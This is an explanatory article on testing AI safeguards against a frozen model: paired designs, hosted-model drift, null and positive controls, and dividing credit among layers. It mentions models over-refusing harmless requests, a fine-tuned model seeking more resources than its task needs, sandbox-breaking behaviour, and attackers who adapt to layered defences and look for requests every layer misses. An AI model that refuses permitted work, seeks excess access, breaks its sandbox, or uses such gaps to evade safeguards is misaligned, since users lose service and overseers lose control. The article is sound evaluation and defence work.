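# Testing safeguards on an unchanged AI model: controlled comparisons of a frozen baseline with layered protections

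## What does a frozen-model comparison measure?

A large language model is a program that turns text into more text. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, determine how it answers. People rarely use a model on its own. The companies that run chatbots and AI agents add safeguards around it, which are measures meant to reduce harmful behaviour without changing the model's weights. Examples include standing instructions to the model and filters on what users send and receive.

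Safeguards cost money and sometimes get in the way of ordinary users, so it matters how much they achieve. One way to find out is to test them on a frozen model, whose weights, version and generation settings stay the same in every condition of a study. The model answers the same test requests with the safeguards off and with them on, and the tester attributes the difference to the safeguards. The main difficulty is saying exactly what that difference measures and making sure that nothing besides the safeguards contributed to it.

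### A model and the system around it

Anthropic sells one set of model weights as two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos goes to vetted customers with looser safeguards. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. The safeguards were triggered so consistently on Anthropic's hacking tests that Fable performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8. Testing only Fable would therefore measure the system with its safeguards and reveal very little about what the weights can do.

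Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, distinguishes the model from the system around it. A model f with weights θ takes a user's request u and a system prompt s and returns a response r = f_θ(s, u). A classifier then scores the pair (u, r) and replaces the response with a refusal if the score passes a threshold. Only f and its weights θ make up the model. Everything else is part of the system, which is all that a product team can change when it rents the model from someone else.

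The main kinds of safeguard sit at different points on a request's path:

- A safety system prompt is a block of instructions, placed ahead of the user's message, about what the model should decline.
- An input classifier is a separate model that scores the request and can stop it before it reaches the main model.
- An activation probe is a small detector that reads the main model's internal signals as it processes text and flags patterns typical of harmful exchanges.
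- An output classifier scores the answer and can withhold it from the user.
- A tool-call guard checks each action that an AI agent is about to take, such as running a command or sending an email, and blocks those that break its rules.

Safeguards that act on the same request or answer are called layers, and the full stack is the model with all the safeguards under study switched on. Fable 5.1 has two kinds of layer against hacking, a probe that screens all traffic and a separate classifier that checks whatever the probe passes on because it looks cyber-related. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a probe came close to matching a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, and the two together could be more robust than the classifier alone with a hundredth of the computation. A probe needs access to the model's internals, so *PGuard* (2026) distinguishes native guardrails,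 which use the protected model's own signals, from external ones, which run a separate safety model.

A system prompt changes what the model reads, so it can change any answer, including answers to harmless questions, whereas a filter only decides whether to deliver the answer. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) notes that filters before and after generation do not affect the model's inherent capabilities. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) used this property to compare filtering policies on the same text. It stored one answer from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to each of 970 prompts, then worked out what each policy would have delivered. A system prompt cannot be tested on stored answers, because the model has to answer again.

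Safety training has the same goal as safeguards, but it changes the model's weights, so the versions before and after training count as two models in an experiment. Developers sometimes keep both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests on a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. A comparison between such a variant and the finished product with all its filters would measure the combined effect of training and safeguards. A frozen-model comparison uses the trained model as its baseline, which usually refuses many requests already.

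### The average effect on a stated set of items

Each condition of a study is called an arm, such as the model alone or the model with a filter. Arms can also use different versions of the same safeguard. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) kept the underlying model fixed and changed the guard model. With GPT-5 as the guard, the defence success rate was 62.53% and the over-refusal rate was 5.90%; with the older GPT-4o, the rates were 53.61% and 3.73%. Every arm should receive the same test items so that each item's results can be compared across arms, which is called a paired design.

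Two kinds of error are at stake. The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the system fulfils. The false-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. For either one, let Yᵢ(1) be 1 if the system makes the error on item i with the safeguards on and 0 if it does not, and let Yᵢ(0) be the same for the model alone. The effect on that item is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), and the quantity sought is the average over all n items:

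Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

An item contributes −1 if the safeguards removed an error, +1 if they introduced one and 0 if nothing changed. A frozen model can answer the same request with and without the safeguards, whereas a clinical trial has to compare different people because a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it at the same time. Chance still affects the comparison when the settings let the model vary its wording between runs, as they did in Abdulkadir's study. Cognetti and Krishnamachari avoided most of this variation by having the model always pick the most likely next word. When answers vary, Yᵢ becomes a probability, and the tester needs several runs to estimate it.

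In an invented example, a tester has 400 harmful requests and 400 harmless ones that look alarming, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo. The tester counts each answer as either a fulfilment or a refusal.

| Invented example | Model alone | Full stack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled, of 400 | 80 (20%) | 20 (5%) | −60 (−15 points) |
| Harmless requests refused, of 400 | 20 (5%) | 60 (15%) | +40 (+10 points) |

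On average, the full stack lowered harmful compliance by 15 percentage points and raised false refusal by 10. These are net changes, so the stack may still have fulfilled a few harmful requests that the model alone refused. Checking for such cases requires the item-by-item record.

The full stack refuses 380 of the 400 harmful requests, but the model alone already refused 320, so the safeguards added only 60 refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, show how much a guard's block count can overstate its contribution. They put different guards in front of the same model and presented harmful requests as images. With a text-only guard, the system refused 91 of 100 requests. That guard blocked nothing, so all 91 refusals came from the model, and the run can serve as a rough baseline. With a guard that could read images, the system refused all 100. That guard blocked 99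 requests but added only about nine refusals to the baseline.

Classifying every response as fulfilment or refusal is a simplification, since some responses don't fit neatly into either category. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 declining to name a drug dose for injection, then giving specific details on how to make an injection safer. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted any response without a recognisable refusal as an answer. When one of them read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts, six were safe.

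Their results follow the same pattern as the invented ones, though their unfiltered model answered a much larger share of harmful prompts. They screened requests with Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no judgment. With this filter, answers to harmful prompts fell from 527 of 720 to 17, and refusals of safe prompts rose from 3 of 250 to 27. The overall fall in harmful answers was 70.8 percentage points. It was 66.7 points on the 520 prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and 81.5 points on the 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a set that pairs dangerous requests with harmless lookalikes. A different mix of the two sets would therefore have given a different average with the same model and filter.

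A claim based on a frozen-model comparison has to name the set of items tested. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. A frozen-model comparison estimates an effect on the questions in the test. Extending that estimate to the wider population requires further assumptions and adds uncertainty.

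### Why two different models will not do

A confound is anything besides the safeguard that differs between arms and could produce the observed difference. If the arms contain different models, the model itself is a large confound. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 and an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, illustrate the problem. Anthropic tested each model without a system prompt and then with the one used on its consumer site, claude.ai, and measured the share of harmful requests that received no harmful help. The share rose from 94.67% to 99.53% for Fable 5.1 and from 96.34% to 98.54% for Opus 5.

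Comparing only the bare Opus 5 with the prompted Fable 5.1 would not show how much either model gained from its prompt. The gap between them is 3.2 points, while Fable 5.1 gained 4.9 points from its prompt and Opus 5 gained 2.2. The bare Fable 5.1 did worse than the bare Opus 5, so the gap combines the effects of a weaker model and a more effective prompt. Statistical analysis could not separate these effects using only those two results.

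Even the comparison within Fable 5.1 measures only the effect of the whole claude.ai system prompt, which may contain more than safety instructions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) explains that, for software wrapped around a model, the causal estimate applies to the package as implemented. Separating the effects of the layers within a package requires additional experimental arms.

Comparing an old release with a new one also means comparing two different models, which is easy to miss because they share a name. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Better classifiers could explain the drop, but so could a new model whose answers trigger the classifiers less often, or a change in what the testers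 asked for. The figure helps customers estimate how often they will run into a block, but it does not isolate the effect of any safeguard. New weights can change behaviour with no safeguard involved. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other in the comparison.

### Before and after, or side by side

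Using the same model name in every arm does not ensure that the safeguard is the only difference if the arms run at different times. In a before-and-after test, a team might measure the model alone in spring, install a filter, and measure again in summer. The difference in scores then includes the effects of anything else that changed in between. The provider may have updated the model without changing its name, which has to be checked separately. The test may also have changed. Anthropic notes that its scores for previous models vary from those in earlier system cards because of routine updates to the evaluations.

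Zhang and colleagues measured 0 to 10 points of this kind of drift between collection dates in their own experiments. Their largest effects were well above that range, but their smallest were not. A 10-point drift would equal the entire rise in false refusals in the invented example.

Running the arms side by side removes most of the problem. All arms then use the same model version, items and scoring over the same period, and the tester can shuffle the order of requests so that a change partway through affects every arm alike. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, similarly recommends using the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders across whatever evaluators compare, and keeping prompts and settings constant where the aim is to test a specific prompt. The Network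 wrote this guidance for capability tests and left safeguard testing out of scope, but the same reasoning applies to safeguard tests.

### What the comparison leaves open

A well-run comparison supports a causal claim about one model, one package of safeguards and one list of items. Comparing the arms does not show whether those items represent real use. The invented test, for instance, has as many harmless requests as harmful ones, a mixture few real services would see.

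A result from one frozen model also doesn't automatically apply to another. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tested two safeguards on six models acting as agents, comparing each with a plain baseline. A guardrail that intervened while the agent was acting raised every model's safety score by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Safety instructions in the system prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points but had little or inconsistent effect on stronger models.

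Sometimes even the direction of the effect differs between models. Gringras tested six models on their own and inside scaffolds, which are programs that split a task into steps or hand it to several copies of a model. Scaffolds are not safeguards, but they also leave the model's weights unchanged. With one scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse than it did on its own, and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better, on the same items testing whether a model flatters its user. Averaging the two results would have shown an improvement of only one point.

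## How can one be sure the model stayed the same?

A frozen-model comparison supports a claim about one model, so the tester has to know that the same model answered in every arm. This is fairly easy when the weights sit on the tester's own computer, but harder with a hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers and which the tester requests by name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the name refers to a whole service, including its weights, system prompts, filters, software and hardware. The provider can change any of these without changing the name.

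The same model can give different answers to the same request even if nothing changes, so the tester has to keep the model as constant as possible and measure how much the results still vary.

### What to fix and record

Apart from the safeguard, every arm should use the same model and settings. The tester should record the following so that someone else can repeat the test:

- **Model:** a hash of the weights file (a short code that changes if anything in the file changes) or, for a hosted model, the name of a dated snapshot. A general name such as gpt-4o can start pointing to a newer version.
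- **Numerical precision:** the number of bits used to store each weight. Some providers may round the weights to save money.
- **Generation settings:** the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word, the random seed, the maximum length of an answer, and whether the model reasons before answering.
- **Route:** the provider, region and account, the time of each request, and any code identifying the server. If a gateway such as OpenRouter passes requests on to many providers, the tester should choose one and stay with it.
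- **Tools:** the version of each program or search service that an agent can use.
- **Safeguard:** the exact text of the system prompt, the version of each classifier, and the score at which it blocks.

Two 2026 studies by Jerry Kaplan, a lecturer at Stanford, show why precision and reasoning belong on this list. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, September 2026) used a language model to grade answers from 1 to 7. Rounding a small model's weights from 16 bits to 4 made no detectable difference on English prose. At 3 bits, the grade fell by 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics.

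For *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. Kaplan then tested whether the model would seek more resources or access than its task required. With reasoning on, it gave the acceptable answer about as often as a version trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it did so 30 percentage points less often. A tester who changed the reasoning setting between arms could easily mistake the effect of that change for the effect of a safeguard.

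### Hosted models change without notice

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users noticed that it had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, but the model kept its name throughout. As Ristea and Mavroudis note, researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. Providers also accidentally change what users receive. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites an Anthropic report on three bugs in 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

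To find out how often such changes happen, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. Each endpoint is one model served by one provider. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first words of the answer. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers looked for shifts far outside each endpoint's usual range.

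They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a one-week study has a less than 2% chance of encountering a change on an average endpoint, whereas two rounds of testing six months apart have about 0.4 changes between them on average. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download but these users were renting. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. No provider confirmed a change, and the method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software.

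Using a dated snapshot is safer than using a general model name, but it doesn't guarantee that the whole service stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026 and recorded the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI returned to identify the serving configuration. Across 69,600 responses, each name, including the dated snapshots, returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no single code accounted for more than 19% of the responses for any name.

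A new code may reflect only a change of server, so it does not prove that the model behaves differently. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o had 129 codes in this survey, yet Chauvin and colleagues had detected no change in it between June and December 2025. The two results cover different periods, so they are compatible. OpenAI has since marked the code as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

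Testers can check for changes themselves by sending a few fixed prompts before, during and after a study. Tracking the probabilities of possible next words costs about $0.14 a year with hourly checks, but only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter returned these probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes prompts on which two possible next words are almost tied. A small change in the model can then change which word it outputs, so testers can detect the change from the answers alone. An alarm from either method is a reason to investigate, but the change may have no effect on safety.

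### Identical requests can get different answers

Most of the variation between answers is deliberate, because at temperatures above zero the model picks each word partly at random. At temperature zero, it always picks the word with the highest score, and the same request often, but not always, produces the same answer.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. To score each possible next word, the computer adds up long lists of numbers and rounds as it goes, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the order of additions can depend on the size of the batch. If two words are nearly tied, the rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the answer then continues from a different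 word.

Rounding alone would not make the results vary, because the same additions in the same order give the same result. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the other cause is usually that a request lands in a different batch each time. Someone testing a hosted model can't control the batching, because it depends on who else is using the service.

An unchanged model can refuse a harmful prompt on one run and help with it on another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models, five times each, and used another model to label every response as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts received more than one label at temperature zero, and 12.6% to 23.6% did at temperature 1.0.

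Some of the instability at temperature zero came from the model doing the labelling. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) found much less instability after checking the labels by hand. The study changed how three small models' requests were batched, and automatic scoring flagged 63 changes in behaviour. Only 17 were real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Many of the others were refusals in different words. In a wider test of 15 models, scored automatically, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%.

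Kadadekar also tested the explanation directly by rerunning 55 of the cases in which the automatic label had changed. The label changed again in 22 cases with standard software, but in none with software that keeps the calculation the same regardless of the batch. Testers who host their own model can use such software.

If the two studies' rates carried over to the 400 harmful requests in the invented example, Larsen's would mean about 20 to 48 requests whose label changed over five runs, and Kadadekar's corrected rate would mean fewer than one. Larsen's rates are higher partly because Larsen counts any change across the five runs and labels partial help separately. Changes in opposite directions tend to cancel in the totals, but in an item-by-item record each one can look like an effect of the safeguard. Averaging repeated runs reduces this problem.

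### Interleave the arms

The most thorough way to run the arms side by side is to interleave them. The tester sends the first request to every arm in random order, then does the same with each later request. An update halfway through the test affects about half the requests in each arm.

Interleaving also reduces the effect of differences between servers. Kaplan found that readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, and so ran the models side by side on one server for most of the main comparisons. Users of a hosted model usually can't choose the server, but interleaving their requests gives each arm roughly the same mix of servers.

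If an update happens partway through, the result is an average over two versions of the model. The tester can use the recorded times to analyse the requests before and after the update separately, or to discard one part and run it again. Testing filters on stored answers, as Cognetti and Krishnamachari did, avoids the problem.

### Compare the baseline with itself

Interleaving makes the comparison fair, but some difference between arms will still arise by chance. To see how much, the tester can run the model alone twice and analyse the two runs as if one of them had a safeguard, which statisticians call a null test. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise or a mistake.

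Kaplan's October study ran a null test on all 40 combinations of model and setting it used, in which each combination answered every question twice and a separate model classified the answers. On questions about seeking resources, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, but the differences went in both directions and averaged only 0.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero in one comparison for questions about accepting human oversight and in none for harmful requests.

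If a safeguard test used the same questions and found a 3-point effect, that would be little more than the usual gap between two runs of one model. The 15-point fall in the invented example would stand out clearly. But the amount of noise depends on the questions, the model and the settings, so each study has to measure its own.

A null test can also catch programming errors if one of the runs passes through the extra code. Kaplan's September study did this with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the full model checks it. In its strict form, this technique provably leaves the distribution of answers unchanged, apart from rounding, so any difference in quality would point to a fault in the code. The test exposed two faults during development. A safeguard could be tested the same way by sending every request through the filter's code with blocking switched off. If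 the results differ from those of the model alone by more than the usual noise, the code is probably altering or losing answers.

The null test has two limits. Two runs on the same afternoon cannot detect changes from month to month, so a longer study should repeat the baseline throughout. The test also does not show whether the scoring is correct. A scorer that labelled every answer a refusal would find no difference between the two runs, or between the model alone and the full stack.

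### Add a change with a known effect

A positive control deals with that last possibility. The tester adds an arm with a change that should have an effect and checks whether the test detects it. In Kaplan's October study, the change was training on entirely harmful medical advice. The resulting model gave the acceptable answer to the questions about seeking resources 12 points less often than a version trained only on correct advice (95% interval 8 to 17 points), so the test could detect a real change of that size.

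A study that detects a large change can't necessarily detect a smaller one, so a good positive control is about as large as the effect the tester hopes to find. With reasoning on, the study could reliably detect changes of about 3 points on those questions. It had only 35 harmful requests, and the smallest change it could reliably detect on them was between 11 and 23 points, depending on the comparison. It could easily have missed a real 10-point effect on those requests.

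Writing down the expected result beforehand also helps. Kaplan did so in the September study, using two shortcuts known to lower answer quality. The test ranked them correctly, but quality fell about twice as much as predicted, partly because the new test included harder problems.

Kaplan's October study retrained its models, which would defeat the purpose of a frozen-model comparison. It did not test safeguards, although the September study argues that the same method would work for safety filtering. A tester who cannot change the weights could add a filter that withholds a random tenth of the model's answers. In the invented example, this should reduce fulfilled harmful requests from 80 to about 72 and raise refused harmless requests from 20 to about 58. If the results are very different, the filter's code or the scoring is probably faulty.

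### When the model changes and the safeguard does not

A model can also change after a test while its safeguard stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026) studied this case in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, using activation probes, which depend on the model's internal signals. They trained probes on the old version of a model and set the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts would trigger a false alarm. Then they replaced the model with a newer version without changing the probes or the threshold.

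They made 18 comparisons, covering 16 updates to public models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Phi families. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. The largest rise came when the basic version of Mistral-7B gave way to the version trained to follow instructions:

| Mistral-7B, basic to instruction-following | Before the update | After, old threshold | After, new threshold |
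|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1.01% | 15.12% | about 1% |
| Harmful prompts missed | 60.4% | 20.9% | 64.9% |

With the old threshold, the probe missed far fewer harmful prompts after the update, but only because it flagged many more prompts of every kind. The same pattern held in all ten comparisons where false alarms doubled. The one large fall in false alarms was more dangerous, because the share of harmful prompts that the probe missed rose from 26% to 64% when Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2.

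The probe still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as before. Its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons. The probe flags a prompt when the prompt's score reaches the threshold T. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more prompts reach T. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve and T cuts off the top 1%. Raising every score by one standard deviation would then increase the false alarm rate to about 9%, and lowering every score by the same amount would reduce it to about 0.04%. Real updates also changed how spread out the scores were.

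Most of the damage came from large updates. False alarms at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the first group, where nearly all the updates turned a basic model into one that follows instructions. The same happened in two comparisons in the second group, which were mostly updates to models that already followed instructions. Shire and Kim caution that the groups also differed in how they presented prompts to the model, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference. They also chose their cut-offs for a large change after seeing the first results.

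An operator who has kept the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold can easily reset it by running them through the new model and picking a threshold that flags 1% of them. In the first group, this brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, but it did not always restore detection. With the new threshold, the probe missed slightly more harmful prompts after the Mistral update in the table than before it, though in most of the other comparisons it did about as well as before or better. These results cover only the first group, which did not include the update that cut detection by half.

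An operator also needs to know when a repair is needed. Shire and Kim compared two checks on probes at many layers of the models. Checking for a drop in AUROC caught about 2% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved. Estimating the new false-alarm rate from the stored harmless prompts caught about 92%, and wrongly flagged about 10% of the other cases.

Model updates can affect some safeguards more than others. A classifier that reads only the user's request gives the same score whichever model answers, but an output classifier's scores could change if an update changes how the model writes. With a probe or an output classifier, an unannounced update in the middle of a study can affect the full stack differently from the model alone, and interleaving will not cancel out the difference. The tester then has to set the threshold again and rerun both arms on the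 new version.

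## Which layer did the work?

Comparing the model alone with the full stack measures only the layers' combined effect. Suppose the full stack in the invented example has two layers, a safety system prompt and an output filter, which together cut fulfilled harmful requests from 80 to 20. The total would be the same whether the prompt or the filter had stopped all 60. An operator who pays to run the filter on every answer would want to know which layer stopped them, and finding out requires more test arms, with some layers on and others off.

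### Choosing the arms

The tester can try each layer alone or add the layers one by one in a fixed order. A leave-one-out design starts from the full stack and switches off one layer at a time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) includes one comparison of this kind, testing all the defences together and then without the output filter. In prompt injection, an attacker uses their own text to override a model's instructions. A full factorial design tests every combination of layers.

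| Design | Arms for k layers | 3 layers | 5 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, then each layer by itself | k + 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Model alone, then layers added in a fixed order | k + 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Full stack, then each layer removed in turn | k + 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Every combination | 2ᵏ | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |

To measure the total effect of all the layers, a design that tests each layer by itself also needs an arm with the full stack, and a leave-one-out design also needs an arm with the model alone. With two layers, both designs then have the same four arms as the factorial design.

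A factorial test can take fewer model runs than the table suggests, because the tester can work out the result of every combination of filters from one set of stored answers. A stack of one system prompt and four filters has 32 combinations but needs only two sets of answers, one with the prompt and one without.

In any design, the other layers must keep the same settings when one layer is turned on or off. Cognetti and Krishnamachari found that the system answered 17 of 720 harmful prompts when Jev screened requests at a threshold of 0.5. They also tested a tiered version, in which Jev blocked requests that scored 0.9 or more, passed those below 0.3, and checked the model's answers to the rest. This version answered 40 harmful prompts. The increase came from the new input thresholds, because with those thresholds and the answer check off, the system answered 47. The check therefore stopped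 seven harmful answers, but it also blocked answers to six harmless prompts.

### Credit depends on the order

In the invented example, the four arms give these numbers of fulfilled harmful requests, out of 400:

| Invented example | Output filter off | Output filter on |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt off | 80 | 32 |
| System prompt on | 40 | 20 |

If the tester adds the prompt first, fulfilled requests fall from 80 to 40, so the prompt gets credit for 40. The filter then lowers the count from 40 to 20 and gets credit for 20. If the tester adds the filter first, the count falls from 80 to 32, so the filter gets credit for 48. The prompt then lowers it to 20 and gets credit for only 12. The credits total 60 in both orders, and the data provide no basis for calling either order the right one.

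The two layers overlap. Alone, one stops 40 requests and the other 48, a total of 88, but together they stop only 60. Assuming neither layer causes new failures, 28 of those 60 requests are ones either layer would stop by itself. Testing each layer alone counts those 28 twice. Leave-one-out doesn't count them at all, because when one layer is removed, the other still stops them. It therefore credits the layers with 12 and 20 requests, a total of only 32.

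The relevant figure depends on the decision. An operator who already runs both layers and is considering dropping the prompt should look at the 12. An operator with no safeguards and money for only one layer should compare 40 with 48.

For a single division of the credit, the tester can average over the orders. This average is the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. The prompt gets (40 + 12)/2 = 26 and the filter gets (48 + 20)/2 = 34, which sum to 60. With k layers there are k! orders. If v(S) is the number of failures that a set of layers S removes, the credit of layer i is

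φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out layer i. The credits always add up to the total, but calculating them takes all 2ᵏ arms. The Shapley value is also just a fair way of keeping accounts. No operator in the invented example could add or remove the prompt and see the count change by 26.

### Factorial results from real stacks

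*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) published all eight arms for a customer-support chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. One layer screens the user's message. Another labels each piece of text by its source, tells the model which sources outrank which, and scans the documents for hidden instructions. The last checks the answer. Averaged over three models, attacks succeeded 71.4% of the time with no layers and 11.3% with all three. The credits below, in percentage points, follow from the published rates:

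| Layer | Credit when alone | Credit when removed from the full stack | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input screening | 27.2 | 11.1 | 18.1 |
| Source labelling | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.5 |
| Output check | 32.8 | 20.2 | 25.5 |
| Sum | 79.6 | 46.7 | 60.1 |

The ranking of the layers depends on the test design. Input screening ranks second when each layer works alone and last when the tester removes layers from the full stack. By the paper's own figures, the combined effect is 60.1 points, less than the 79.6-point sum of the individual contributions, although the paper concludes that the combined effect is larger.

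Those figures need some caution anyway. Input screening alone wrongly stopped or altered 5.1% of harmless queries, but the full stack did so for only 4.8%. The full stack's rate should not be lower, because screening comes first and receives the same messages in both arms, and later layers cannot undo its blocks.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports a more careful factorial experiment on a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. After registering the hypotheses, He planted false documents in the system's library and ran all eight combinations of three protective layers three times each. Used alone, a filter that excluded documents missing from an approved list raised accuracy under attack by 43.5 percentage points. It added only 14.8 points when a layer that checked answers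 against their cited evidence was already on.

The answer-checking layer lowered accuracy in every combination because it withheld answers that would have been correct. The remaining layer, which checked the system's graph of facts, changed accuracy by between −2.8 and +2.8 points. Accuracy with no defence varied from 38.9% to 47.2% across three runs, so effects this small could easily be noise.

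Adding a layer can even let more attacks through. In one test in *TRIS* (2026), which also defends against planted documents, 9% of attacks succeeded with all three layers on and 3% with only two. *TRIS* attributes this to the third layer's tendency to flag clean documents. Comparing only the bare system with the full stack would have shown a large improvement, but not that removing one layer would stop more attacks.

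### Do layers multiply protection?

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, only if the second layer stops the attacks that got past the first as often as it stops attacks in general. The usual argument for layers, that their miss rates multiply, depends on this assumption.

In the invented example, the model fulfills 80 harmful requests with no safeguards, 40 with the prompt alone and 32 with the filter alone. If each layer stopped the same share regardless of the other, using both would leave 80 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 16. Instead, 20 remain, because the filter stops 60% of harmful answers on its own but only half of those that get past the prompt.

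Such shared misses can arise because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 40 of the 80 requests are easy and 40 are hard. The prompt misses 10 easy ones and 30 hard ones, and the filter misses 8 easy ones and 24 hard ones. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both layers will miss about 2 of the same easy requests and 18 of the same hard ones, or about 20 in total.

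The prompt might also change the answers, for example by making the model word harmful ones more cautiously, so that the filter no longer recognises them. The item-by-item record helps distinguish these explanations. If the filter alone had caught several of the 20 requests that got past both layers, and repeated runs rule out chance, then the prompt has probably made harmful answers harder for the filter to catch.

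Shared misses matter more as the layers get better. In the invented example, the two layers' misses have a correlation of about 0.2, which raises the number of requests that get through by a quarter, from 16 to 20. If each layer missed only 10% of attacks, the same correlation would raise the share that both miss from 1% to 2.8%. Multiplying the two miss rates would then underestimate the attacks that get through by almost a factor of three.

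Layers can also do better than multiplication predicts. In the customer-support chatbot, multiplying the shares of successful attacks that each layer left predicts an attack success rate of 17.3% for the full stack, but the reported rate was 11.3%. Input screening and the output check together did worse than predicted, letting through 26.7% of attacks rather than 23.9%. Source labelling and the output check did better, letting through 22.4% rather than 28.0%. A plausible reason is that source labelling covers the retrieved documents, which input screening does not cover. Finding out whether two layers miss the same attacks requires an arm with both turned on.

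These rates also depend on who is attacking. A determined attacker looks for the shared misses, the requests that get past every layer. The STACK study, which Cognetti and Krishnamachari cite, found that safeguards with several stages remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

### What it means to switch a layer off

Switching off an output filter is simple, because the system then delivers every answer. Switching off a layer that handles only the cases passed on by earlier layers is harder, because the tester must decide what happens to those cases.

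Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied this with a gateway from their own research group that checks AI agents' tool calls for prompt injection. Earlier layers settle the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a classifier. In a test of 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious, the classifier received 7,453. How much it seemed to contribute depended on what "off" meant:

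| What happens to the classifier's cases when it is off | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| The gateway treats them as allowed, subject to later checks | 674 |
| They stay unresolved, and the gateway blocks most of them | 135 |
| The gateway treats them as malicious, its normal response when the classifier fails | 12 |

The researchers then left the classifier in place but overwrote its verdicts. Labeling everything malicious changed 12 decisions, and labeling everything harmless changed 140. The verdict could affect the outcome only in these 152 cases, all of which were attacks, so even a perfect classifier in that position could not have done better than labeling everything malicious.

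They confirmed this by putting a much stronger classifier in the same place, where it changed only 16 decisions. In an earlier layer, it changed 1,015. Almost 97% of the cases that reached the original position were attacks, and the gateway's rules released very few cases whatever the classifier's verdict. So a layer can appear to contribute little because of where it sits, even if it classifies well.

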